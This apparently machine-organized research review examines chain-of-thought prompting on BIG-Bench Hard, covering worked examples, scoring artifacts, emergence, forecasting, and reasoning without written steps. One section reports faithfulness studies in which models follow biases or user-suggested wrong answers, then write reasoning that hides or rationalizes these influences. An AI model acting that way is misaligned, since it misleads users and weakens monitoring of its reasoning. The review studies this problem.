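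## Whether the worked examples taught the procedure

The CoT prompts for BBH contain solution methods that people worked out, such as the order of operations in the Boolean expressions prompt. Part of the improvement on BBH may therefore come from what the prompt writers knew about each task rather than from abilities the models already had.

Who writes the worked examples can make a large difference. When Wei, Wang and colleagues tried to write a CoT prompt for reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that let the model do the task perfectly. On a coin-flip task, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one author's steps and 71.4% with another's, compared with 49.0% without steps. The choice of author mattered much less on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, where three authors' prompts gave 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%.

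### Problems larger than the examples

A model that had learned a general method from the examples should be able to apply it to bigger problems of the same kind. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and stack the rest on it in the stated order. The examples showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. The table gives the percentage solved out of 261 such problems.

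| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Worked steps that explain planning in general | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Worked steps for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Worked steps for single stacks only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The general sentence barely helped, so on this puzzle the examples supplied something the models did not come up with themselves. But accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew. The researchers concluded that the models match patterns in very specific examples and do not learn general procedures. Their table supports only part of this. The prompt written for any Blocksworld problem teaches a broader method (take everything apart, then rebuild), yet it kept most of GPT-4's gain and beat the narrower prompt on Claude 3 Opus.

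The first chain-of-thought paper had already found a milder version of the same decline on the task of joining the last letters of several words. When the worked examples had two words each, PaLM 540B got about 99% right on two words, 94.8% on three and 63.0% on four. Accuracy fell more slowly on coin flips. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes with up to four flips, and its accuracy did not drop below 90% until there were 31.

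Accuracy could fall as problems get larger because the model never learned the general method, or because it knows the method but makes mistakes applying it. Stechly and colleagues argue that it never learned the method. They tested five models on all 118 calculations that combine two one-digit numbers into a one-digit result, and every model answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions built from such calculations. But a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost bracket at each step and copy the rest correctly. If it did each step correctly 97% of the time, it would complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

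Some failures clearly have more to do with method. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes models that were given worked examples of the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their replies copied the style of the examples but often failed to reach the solution. The game requires trying combinations and abandoning the ones that fail, and a single line of steps does not demonstrate that process well.

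### Equations, dots and late explanations

Wei, Wang and colleagues changed the examples in three ways to find out which part mattered. They ran most of these tests on LaMDA 137B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the examples show | GSM8K | Date understanding | Sports | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 21.5 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | – | – | – |
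| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 21.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 20.9 | 63.0 | 50.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 26.8 | 85.8 | 99.6 |

The equation version keeps the calculation but removes the sentences around it. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, it raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, while full steps reached 57.9%. On GSM8K, the model often could not translate the question into an equation in one step. One problem describes a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With full steps, it first calculated the second score as 5, then added the two scores to get 9.

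The dots were a test of whether extra passes through the network are enough to improve scores. The model wrote one dot for each character of the equation, which gave it more computation but no place to record results. Its scores stayed close to the answer-only ones. This finding may not extend beyond the models and tasks of 2022, because *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites later experiments in which meaningless tokens preserved much of the gain on some tasks.

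Putting the steps after the answer is the most direct test of whether the worked examples taught the procedure. The prompt still contains every worked method, but the model has to commit to an answer before it can write any steps. It did no better than with answer-only examples on GSM8K, dates and coin flips, and only slightly better on sports. So having the method in the prompt was not enough. The model may still have learned the method from the examples, but it had to write out the steps before answering to benefit.

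### Examples with wrong reasoning

If a model learns its method from the worked examples, it should do badly when the examples show a wrong method. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the GSM8K examples so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered solution starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

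On a sample of 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, 48.5% with valid steps and 39.5% with invalid ones. The paper says that invalid steps preserve over 80–90% of performance, measured as a share of the whole score with valid steps. On GSM8K, they preserve 73% of the improvement over answer-only prompting.

Even with bad reasoning in the examples, the model's own steps were almost always valid when its final answer was right, so it must have learned how to solve such problems in training. Other changes to the examples lowered the score far more. Putting the parts of the steps in random order reduced it to 23.1%, and using steps about unrelated people and numbers reduced it to 11.0%, below the answer-only score. The examples seem to have led the model to start with the facts in the question and proceed in order.

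Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 23 BBH tasks with Codex. One of their altered examples includes the inference that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Another includes the claim that Boolean logic does not permit double negatives because English does not. On average, Codex did almost as well with the altered examples as with valid ones, and better than with answer-only examples. The researchers concluded that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main source of the gain.

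This evidence that the examples didn't teach the procedure is weaker than it looks. The altered Boolean example still gives the correct order of operations before misapplying it, so Codex could have learned the rules from it. All the altered examples also end in the correct answer. Since the best prompt varied from task to task, an average over 23 tasks could hide large losses on the few tasks where the procedure matters most.

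### Examples from other tasks

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, gave models three examples from other BBH tasks. These showed step-by-step reasoning but not how to solve the task being tested. The table gives average BBH scores in percent.

| Model | Source of examples | Answer-only | CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Same task | 55 | 72 | 17 |
| text-davinci-003 | Other tasks | 50 | 55 | 5 |
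| PaLM 2-S* (tuned for code) | Same task | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| PaLM 2-S* (tuned for code) | Other tasks | 45 | 47 | 2 |

More than two-thirds of the gain disappeared for both models. Some of the loss may come from confusion about the answer format, since answer-only scores also fell by 4 or 5 points. Even so, the drop is the best evidence that the BBH results depended on examples written for each task.

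Wrong steps in the examples do little harm, while steps from another task are almost useless, probably because the examples mainly provide a layout for the solution. In the shuffled objects task, they show that it helps to list who holds what after every swap. An example with a mistake in the list would still show this, but an example about calendar dates would not. On a task like this, the layout is most of the procedure, so it is fair to say that the prompt teaches the procedure, even though the model has to work out every entry.

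### Programs in place of written steps

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex write a Python program for each question, then ran the program in an interpreter. This separated choosing a method from carrying it out, and Sprague and colleagues later separated the two as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four tasks are from BBH, and GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K in which one number per question is replaced with a random number of up to seven digits.

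| Task | Answer-only | CoT | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Colored objects | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Penguins in a table | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Date understanding | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |

Codex could write a correct program for nearly every counting question, but it got more than a quarter of them wrong when it worked in words. Large numbers also led to errors in its chain-of-thought solutions, where Codex mostly kept the right method but failed at the arithmetic. The researchers compared 25 pairs of solutions to the same problem with small and large numbers, and the reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs. Codex also needed an interpreter to run its programs. When it had to work out the results itself, it scored only 23.2% on GSM8K.

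These results offer another explanation for the failures on large Blocksworld problems. In the colored objects task, which asks about a row of items, CoT accuracy became erratic and fell as the row got longer, while the programs stayed close to 100%. So a drop in accuracy on larger problems does not prove that the model lacks a general method.

However, Codex's prompts included example programs for each task, so its high scores do not show whether it learned the method from them. *Chain of Code* provides some evidence by also testing examples from other tasks. In the main version of its method, the model writes a program, Python runs the lines it can, and the model predicts the results of the rest, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. This raised text-davinci-003's BBH average to 84% with examples from the same task, but only to 61% with examples from other tasks.

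A simpler version, in which Python had to run the whole program, scored 48% and 35%. Python does arithmetic and handles lists without error, so the 13-point difference must come from programs that used a wrong method, would not run or gave the answer in the wrong form. The task-specific examples therefore seem to have helped the model decide what to do as well as do it accurately.

### Which findings carry over to newer models

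At least in mathematics, it is mostly older and weaker models that need worked examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without examples on GSM8K and MATH. Both kinds of prompt told the model to reason step by step. Examples clearly helped LLaMA 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2. Stronger models, such as the larger ones in the Qwen 2.5 series, usually did as well or better without them. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference to these stronger models.

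Examples had appeared to help the newer models because of a scoring problem. Common test programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, but without examples the models tended to put the answer in a LaTeX box, which the programs misread. Once the researchers corrected this, the examples' advantage disappeared.

On BBH, too, Qwen 2.5 7B did well on web of lies and three shuffled objects without any examples. It had already learned in training whatever the 2022 prompts taught about these tasks. But the 2024 models still needed examples for Blocksworld.

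The finding about invalid reasoning extends beyond the models of 2022. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that examples with invalid steps barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K, where GPT-4 still got 89.5%. Stechly and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 96.8% on coin flips when the examples had incorrect steps and 98.9% when they had correct ones. The cross-task results are harder to apply to current models, because they come from text-davinci-003 and PaLM 2, which may have needed task-specific examples more.

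### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

All these experiments measure how a prompt affects accuracy, so they do not establish that the steps a model writes are the reason for its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this by biasing prompts for BBH tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the answer options so that the correct one always came in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose that position on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, yet the models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning and justified whichever answer they gave.

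Chains from later reasoning models mention such influences more often, but still not reliably. When the prompt contained a suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that tests of this kind can exaggerate the problem, because a chain can leave out one influence and still contain calculations the model needed.

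The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the type of question. In tests reported in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), the user suggested a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, the open-weight model Tulu-3 adopted the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered at once, but on only 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96% to 65%. The researchers searched 109 chains in which Tulu-3 or another model, OLMo-2, had adopted the suggestion on a knowledge question, and found none that mentioned it. Reasoning seems to displace the bias when the model calculates an answer, but when it discusses a fact, it can still rationalize the suggestion.

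Models may also be more likely to mention a hint that takes some work to use. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), eleven models had to decode a hint, for example by doing arithmetic. They tended to write out the decoding, even when they could have done it without writing. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that the way someone's preference reaches a reasoning model, for instance in the user's message or in a tool's output, also affects whether the model states that it is tailoring its answer to that preference.

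Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answers depended on the steps it wrote. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one of its steps, deleted everything after the error and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. The model could recover by writing correct steps after the error, so a low rate does not mean that the steps were useless. The BBH figure may be somewhat too high, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the planted error in some of the failures.

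The BBH average combines tasks with very different rates, such as 16.2% on the sarcasm task and 96.8% on geometric shapes. The kind of error also mattered. In multistep arithmetic, inserted statements such as a confident wrong answer misled the model in roughly a fifth of cases, while changing a number or an operation in its working misled it in 64.5%. So on that task the model often relied on its written intermediate results, even though it could dismiss a false claim about the final answer.

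## Whether the flat curves came from scoring or from models still too small

The curves may also have looked flat because the scoring hid steady progress, or because the models were just short of the size at which scores begin to rise.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress

A score can stay near zero while a model improves, if the test gives credit only when every part of an answer is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this idea into a simple model. They assume that the error on each token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly too. If an answer needs *k* correct tokens or steps, and errors are independent, then

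accuracy ≈ *p*ᵏ

For an answer with five steps:

| Probability that one step is right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right (%) | 0.2 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 32.8 | 59.0 | 77.4 | 95.1 |
| Average number of wrong steps | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only 3 points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Yet the average number of wrong steps falls by one in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the formula's curves look much like the published ones.

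Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, and raising it to 0.51 changes the score to one.

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As model size increased, accuracy on the longer answers stayed low and then jumped. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions, and with these even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

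"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used an existing hand-made list of BIG-bench tasks where performance jumped suddenly as models grew. More than 92% of the jumps occurred under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact string match, though some of that share probably reflects how common these two metrics are. The paper also rescored the outputs of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps it examined disappeared. It produced artificial jumps in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

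Some jumps may be chance findings, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations, although the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues puts the number at about a million. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that sudden jumps never happen, and they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

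### Replies to the scoring argument

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei answered that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A smoother metric would matter a lot if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. This is a good reason to keep reporting accuracy, but it does not show that the models themselves changed suddenly.

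The jumps also remain under some other metrics. Wei, Tay and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for wording close to the target, and scores still rose sharply at the same model size as under the original metrics.

Researchers had already looked for hidden progress on six BIG-bench tasks using LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. The loss improved even among the smaller models, whose accuracy stayed near chance. On the three tasks with answer options, however, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. This can happen without any progress on the task. A guesser that gives 99% to one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.31, and one that always gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.69, but both are right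 half the time. The probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose at the same size.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raise the same objection to the Brier score. They worked out what a guesser would score on the four LaMDA tasks in the "mirage" paper, assuming each score there had been divided by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than the guesser. On this reading, the smooth curves for the smaller models show their guesses becoming less confident.

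Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it makes the jumps an illusion. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, yet the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises abruptly. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, particularly those that require a chain of reasoning where one error can ruin the rest. People often can't tell in advance which simpler skills such a task combines, so a smooth curve for each skill doesn't help them predict when a model will succeed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

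### What scoring can explain on BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun and colleagues scored answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts the same way, by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. On the web of lies task, the largest Flan-PaLM got 59.6% when it answered directly and 100% when it wrote out steps first. Scoring alone therefore can't explain why the curve changed.

Scoring could still have hidden slow gains under answer-only prompting. The *p*ᵏ formula for tokens does not apply directly to web of lies, because the answer is a single word, but the cutoff between "yes" and "no" could hide an improvement. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% when the right answer is yes and 30% when it is no. It can partly tell the two kinds of question apart, but it always answers "no" and scores about 50%. On multistep arithmetic, where an answer can have several digits, exact-match scoring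 could also hide answers that were getting closer to the right one.

All-or-nothing scoring may also help explain why the CoT curve was so steep. In web of lies, one wrong judgement reverses every later one, and a second error reverses them back. If a model makes *k* independent judgements and each is right with probability *p*, then

P(final answer right) = ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)ᵏ

With five judgements, the final answer is right 50.5% of the time when *p* is 0.7, 53.9% when it is 0.8, 66.4% when it is 0.9 and 90.8% when it is 0.98. Flan-PaLM's score with written steps rose from 49.6% at 8 billion parameters to 89.6% at 62 billion. An improvement from about 80% to 98% on each judgement would be enough for a jump of roughly that size. Missing answers from the smaller model could also account for some of it.

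### How far 250 questions can distinguish a model from a guesser

A flat curve may also result from a test with too few questions. A guesser's score on 250 yes-or-no questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. With answer-only prompts, the two smaller Flan-PaLM models scored 51.6% and 48.4% on web of lies, each half a standard error from the 50% expected by chance. The largest model scored 59.6%, three standard errors above chance. A guesser would do that well about one time in 700.

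A related result makes luck an even less likely explanation. Wei, Hou and colleagues gave the largest model another 1,000 steps of training on tasks in which arbitrary symbols replaced the usual labels. The model then scored 67.6% on web of lies without writing out its reasoning, more than five standard errors above chance, while smaller models with similar training stayed near 50%. The answer-only curve for Flan-PaLM had therefore begun to rise at the largest size, even though the original PaLM's had not.

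Smaller gains would have gone unnoticed. A model with a true accuracy of 52% on yes-or-no questions would need a test of about 2,500 questions for its expected score to be two standard errors above chance. On multistep arithmetic, answer-only scores of 0.8%, 2.0% and 0.4% mean two, five and one correct answers out of 250, too few to show any trend. A model with a true success rate of 1% would get every question wrong on 8% of such tests.

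But sampling error can't explain the largest differences between prompts. On web of lies, the 62-billion-parameter model gained 41 points when it wrote out its reasoning steps, and on multistep arithmetic the largest model's correct answers rose from one to 82.

### Flat curves that rose without written steps

If the models were too small, larger ones should do better with the same answer-only prompts, and on many tasks they already had. The hand-sorted list by Wei, Tay and colleagues covers all 23 BBH tasks, using scores from before those tasks were chosen for BBH.

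| Answer-only curve in BIG-bench | BBH tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose steadily with size | Date understanding, object counting, penguins in a table, colored objects |
| Near chance, then rose with GPT-3 or LaMDA | Logical deduction, sports sentences, word sorting |
| Near chance until PaLM | Causal judgement, disambiguation, geometric shapes, hyperbaton, sarcasm, temporal sequences |
| Near chance in every model | Formal fallacies, multistep arithmetic, navigate, translation errors, shuffled objects, web of lies |
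| Above chance, but unrelated to size | Boolean expressions, nested brackets, ruin names |
| Fell with size | Movie recommendation |

Without written steps, scores on nine of the 23 tasks had stayed near chance in smaller models and then risen in larger ones. Six of these rose with PaLM, but size may not be the only reason, because PaLM also differed from earlier models in training data and design. The trend on the movie task also depended on the setting. Scores fell with size in BIG-bench, but in Flan-PaLM, with the BBH prompts, the answer-only score rose from 74.4% to 84.0%.

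Word in Context, a test of word meaning, provides a cleaner comparison. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, although Chinchilla had taken about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. (GPT-3 reached about 55% on one set of questions with more examples in its prompt, but the advantage did not hold on the official test set.) PaLM's score jumped above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters (about 3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs), without the new architecture once proposed. Each answer is a single choice, so the earlier failures can't be explained by scoring that required every token in a long string to be right.

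A flat curve can mean that models are still too small. This could also have explained the flat curves for web of lies and shuffled objects, but in 2022 chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on both tasks at a model size where answer-only prompts still gave little or no improvement. Models of that size were therefore at most too small to solve the tasks without writing out the steps.

### Tasks on which larger models first got worse

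Even scores that fall as models grow may rise again at larger sizes. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, selected eleven tasks based on results from models of up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on these tasks. Its largest version, with 540 billion parameters, had taken about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again at 540 billion parameters. Scores improved throughout on one task and kept getting worse on the other four.

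The researchers suggest that each task contains an easier task that can distract the model. In one, the model must treat the expression 998 + 109 as text and give its first digit, so the right answer is 9. A small model can neither add the numbers nor follow this unusual instruction. A medium-sized one has learned to add, so it gets 1107 and answers 1. A larger one can follow the instruction. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, steady gains in two competing skills could produce a curve that first falls and then rises.

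Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining curves flat or U-shaped. When that example also included written steps, PaLM scored close to 100% at every size on a task about a basic rule of logic. The steps helped much less on the task about treating sums as text, where only the largest model gained, by about 6 points. Recovery on a U-shaped curve can be modest. With the original prompts, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest on several tasks.

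Wei regards such curves as some of the best evidence for emergence and doubts that another metric or plot would make them smooth. They do show that extrapolation is risky, since extending the six curves from the contest would have predicted the wrong direction.

### Training loss as a better guide than size

Parameter count is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. Du and colleagues therefore compared models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, along with 28 smaller runs, and tested them on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size.

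On eight datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and grade-school mathematics in each language, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. For the exam questions, the same turning point appeared in the probability given to the correct option and in the Brier score relative to random guessing. A multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt improved from the start, so the answer format alone does not explain the difference. Three BIG-bench tasks also showed turning points.

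The mathematics prompts in this experiment included worked steps. A curve can therefore be flat even with CoT prompting if the model has not learned enough, as the smallest Flan-PaLM's was on web of lies. The loss figure of 2.2 does not apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens.

### Predicting scores before training the larger model

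If jumps follow from gradual changes, they should be predictable. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on their BIG-bench records to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of exemplars. It explained more than 95% of the variation in scores, with a typical error below 5 points, when they held out records at random, and 86% when they held out whole model families and tasks together. It did almost as well on tasks that others had labelled emergent as on the rest (94% against 95%).

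These results are less impressive as forecasts. One of the most predictable tasks was an arithmetic task with a famous jump, probably because the network's training data included the jump in other models or with other numbers of exemplars. That shows similar models' scores jump at similar points, but it would not have helped anyone predict the first jump. Scores were also harder to predict for larger models than for smaller ones.

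Forecasting from small models alone is still difficult. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction of task performance a continuing challenge. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, but these laws frequently fail in realistic settings because of emergent abilities, noisy metrics and differences in training.

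The newest method gets information out of models that score near zero by giving them hints. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some of the words hidden. In a third variant, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token. The researchers then fitted one formula to all the results:

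accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of model size or training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, rescaled to run between *L* and *A*. Accuracy stays flat at the floor *F* until the rescaled curve rises above it. More help has much the same effect as a larger model, so scores with hints show where a small model is on the curve. Setting *H* to zero then lets us forecast a larger model's accuracy without hints.

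The researchers tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained to study scale. Without hints, the models stayed near the floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. When shown half the words of each solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Using the third variant on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three difficult tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

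This is the strongest evidence so far that a flat curve can hide measurable progress. It doesn't prove that every flat curve does, since a model that can finish a half-written solution may still be unable to start one. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Only Delphi was a true series of models built to one recipe, and its forecasts depended on training several copies of most models. With one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

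It can be unclear which of two models is better when both score near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two rankings of seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. One ranking used average score, and the other used the share of questions each model solved at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings agreed barely more than chance would predict.

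## Whether later models can do such tasks without written steps

The models of 2022 did little or no better than guessing on the web of lies and shuffled objects tasks when they had to answer without writing out steps. If newer models can do such tasks under the same restriction, the earlier failures were due to the limits of those models rather than of answering in a single pass. This has become harder to test because many newer models write out some working even when told not to, and Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Researchers therefore force an immediate answer by writing the start of the model's reply and cutting the reply short.

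### BIG-Bench Hard with the answer forced

Ariel and colleagues ran this test on 25 of the 27 BBH files and on the GSM8K math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model could add at most 16 tokens and when it wrote out steps first.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | BBH, forced | BBH, steps | GSM8K, forced | GSM8K, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of smaller open models | up to 35 | 56.0 | 78.6 | 25.9 | 92.1 |
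| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 64.4 | 85.3 | 34.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 125 | 66.2 | 92.8 | 51.2 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 65.8 | 92.2 | 69.2 | 97.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 62.7 | 88.3 | 56.2 | 96.8 |
| Qwen4-Max | not stated | 75.9 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 96.3 |

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, answered only 100 questions per benchmark and was scored slightly more strictly, so its BBH scores could be off by several points. When the researchers asked for the final answer without forcing it, the model scored 84.0% on BBH, 8 points higher than with forced answers, and its responses exceeded 16 tokens on 39% of the questions.

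The two missing BBH files are probably word sorting and nested brackets, which have free-form answers. Excluding those tasks, the largest Flan-PaLM averaged about 60% with answer-only prompts and 69% with steps. The large open models in the table beat it by 3 to 6 points when they answered directly and by 16 to 24 points when they wrote out steps. Even Qwen4-Max improved more with steps than without. The comparison is rough because Flan-PaLM's prompts included three exemplars and the newer models' prompts included none, but most of the progress on BBH since 2022 seems to be in performance with written steps.

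These averages don't show whether any model can now do web of lies or shuffled objects without written steps. Qwen4-Max answered only four questions per task. For the smaller open models, writing out steps instead of being forced to answer directly raised scores by 18 points more on algorithmic tasks than on language tasks. This fits the results from 2024 models, which were still at or near chance on web of lies and the three-object version of shuffled objects when they answered directly.

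Results on GSM8K are very different. PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of the problems with answer-only prompts, while Qwen4-Max solved 90.2% with forced answers. Qwen4-Max also solved 83.9% of the competition problems from MATH-500. The forced answers were limited to sixteen tokens, which leaves room for a number and little else. So unless Qwen4-Max had memorized the answers, PaLM's failure to solve most grade-school problems without written steps was not due to a general limit on transformers.

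### Recalling one fact to find another

Questions that chain facts make it easier to count the dependent steps. To say when Zinedine's closest friend was born, a model has to recall who the friend is and then the friend's birthday. Each such link is called a hop. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that models often answer both parts correctly and still get the combined question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap, which can be written as

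gap = P(combined answer wrong | every single-hop answer right)

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on questions chosen to be hard to guess, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall 43 and then the winner for 1943, George de Hevesy. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age when he died (37, then Nebraska, then goldenrod). Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when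 it could reason first, so it could recall the necessary facts.

The reply had to contain only the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply, showed it 20 solved examples, allowed at most 20 tokens and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%. In some tests, the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

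| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 9.7% and 3.9%. Newer models were therefore much better at chaining facts without written steps, though the improvement was not steady, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

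It is surprising that filler helped, because rows of dots had not helped LaMDA in 2022. Like the dots, filler adds parallel computation but no extra layers and no place to record results. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from too little parallel computation, or from how the models used it, rather than from too few layers.

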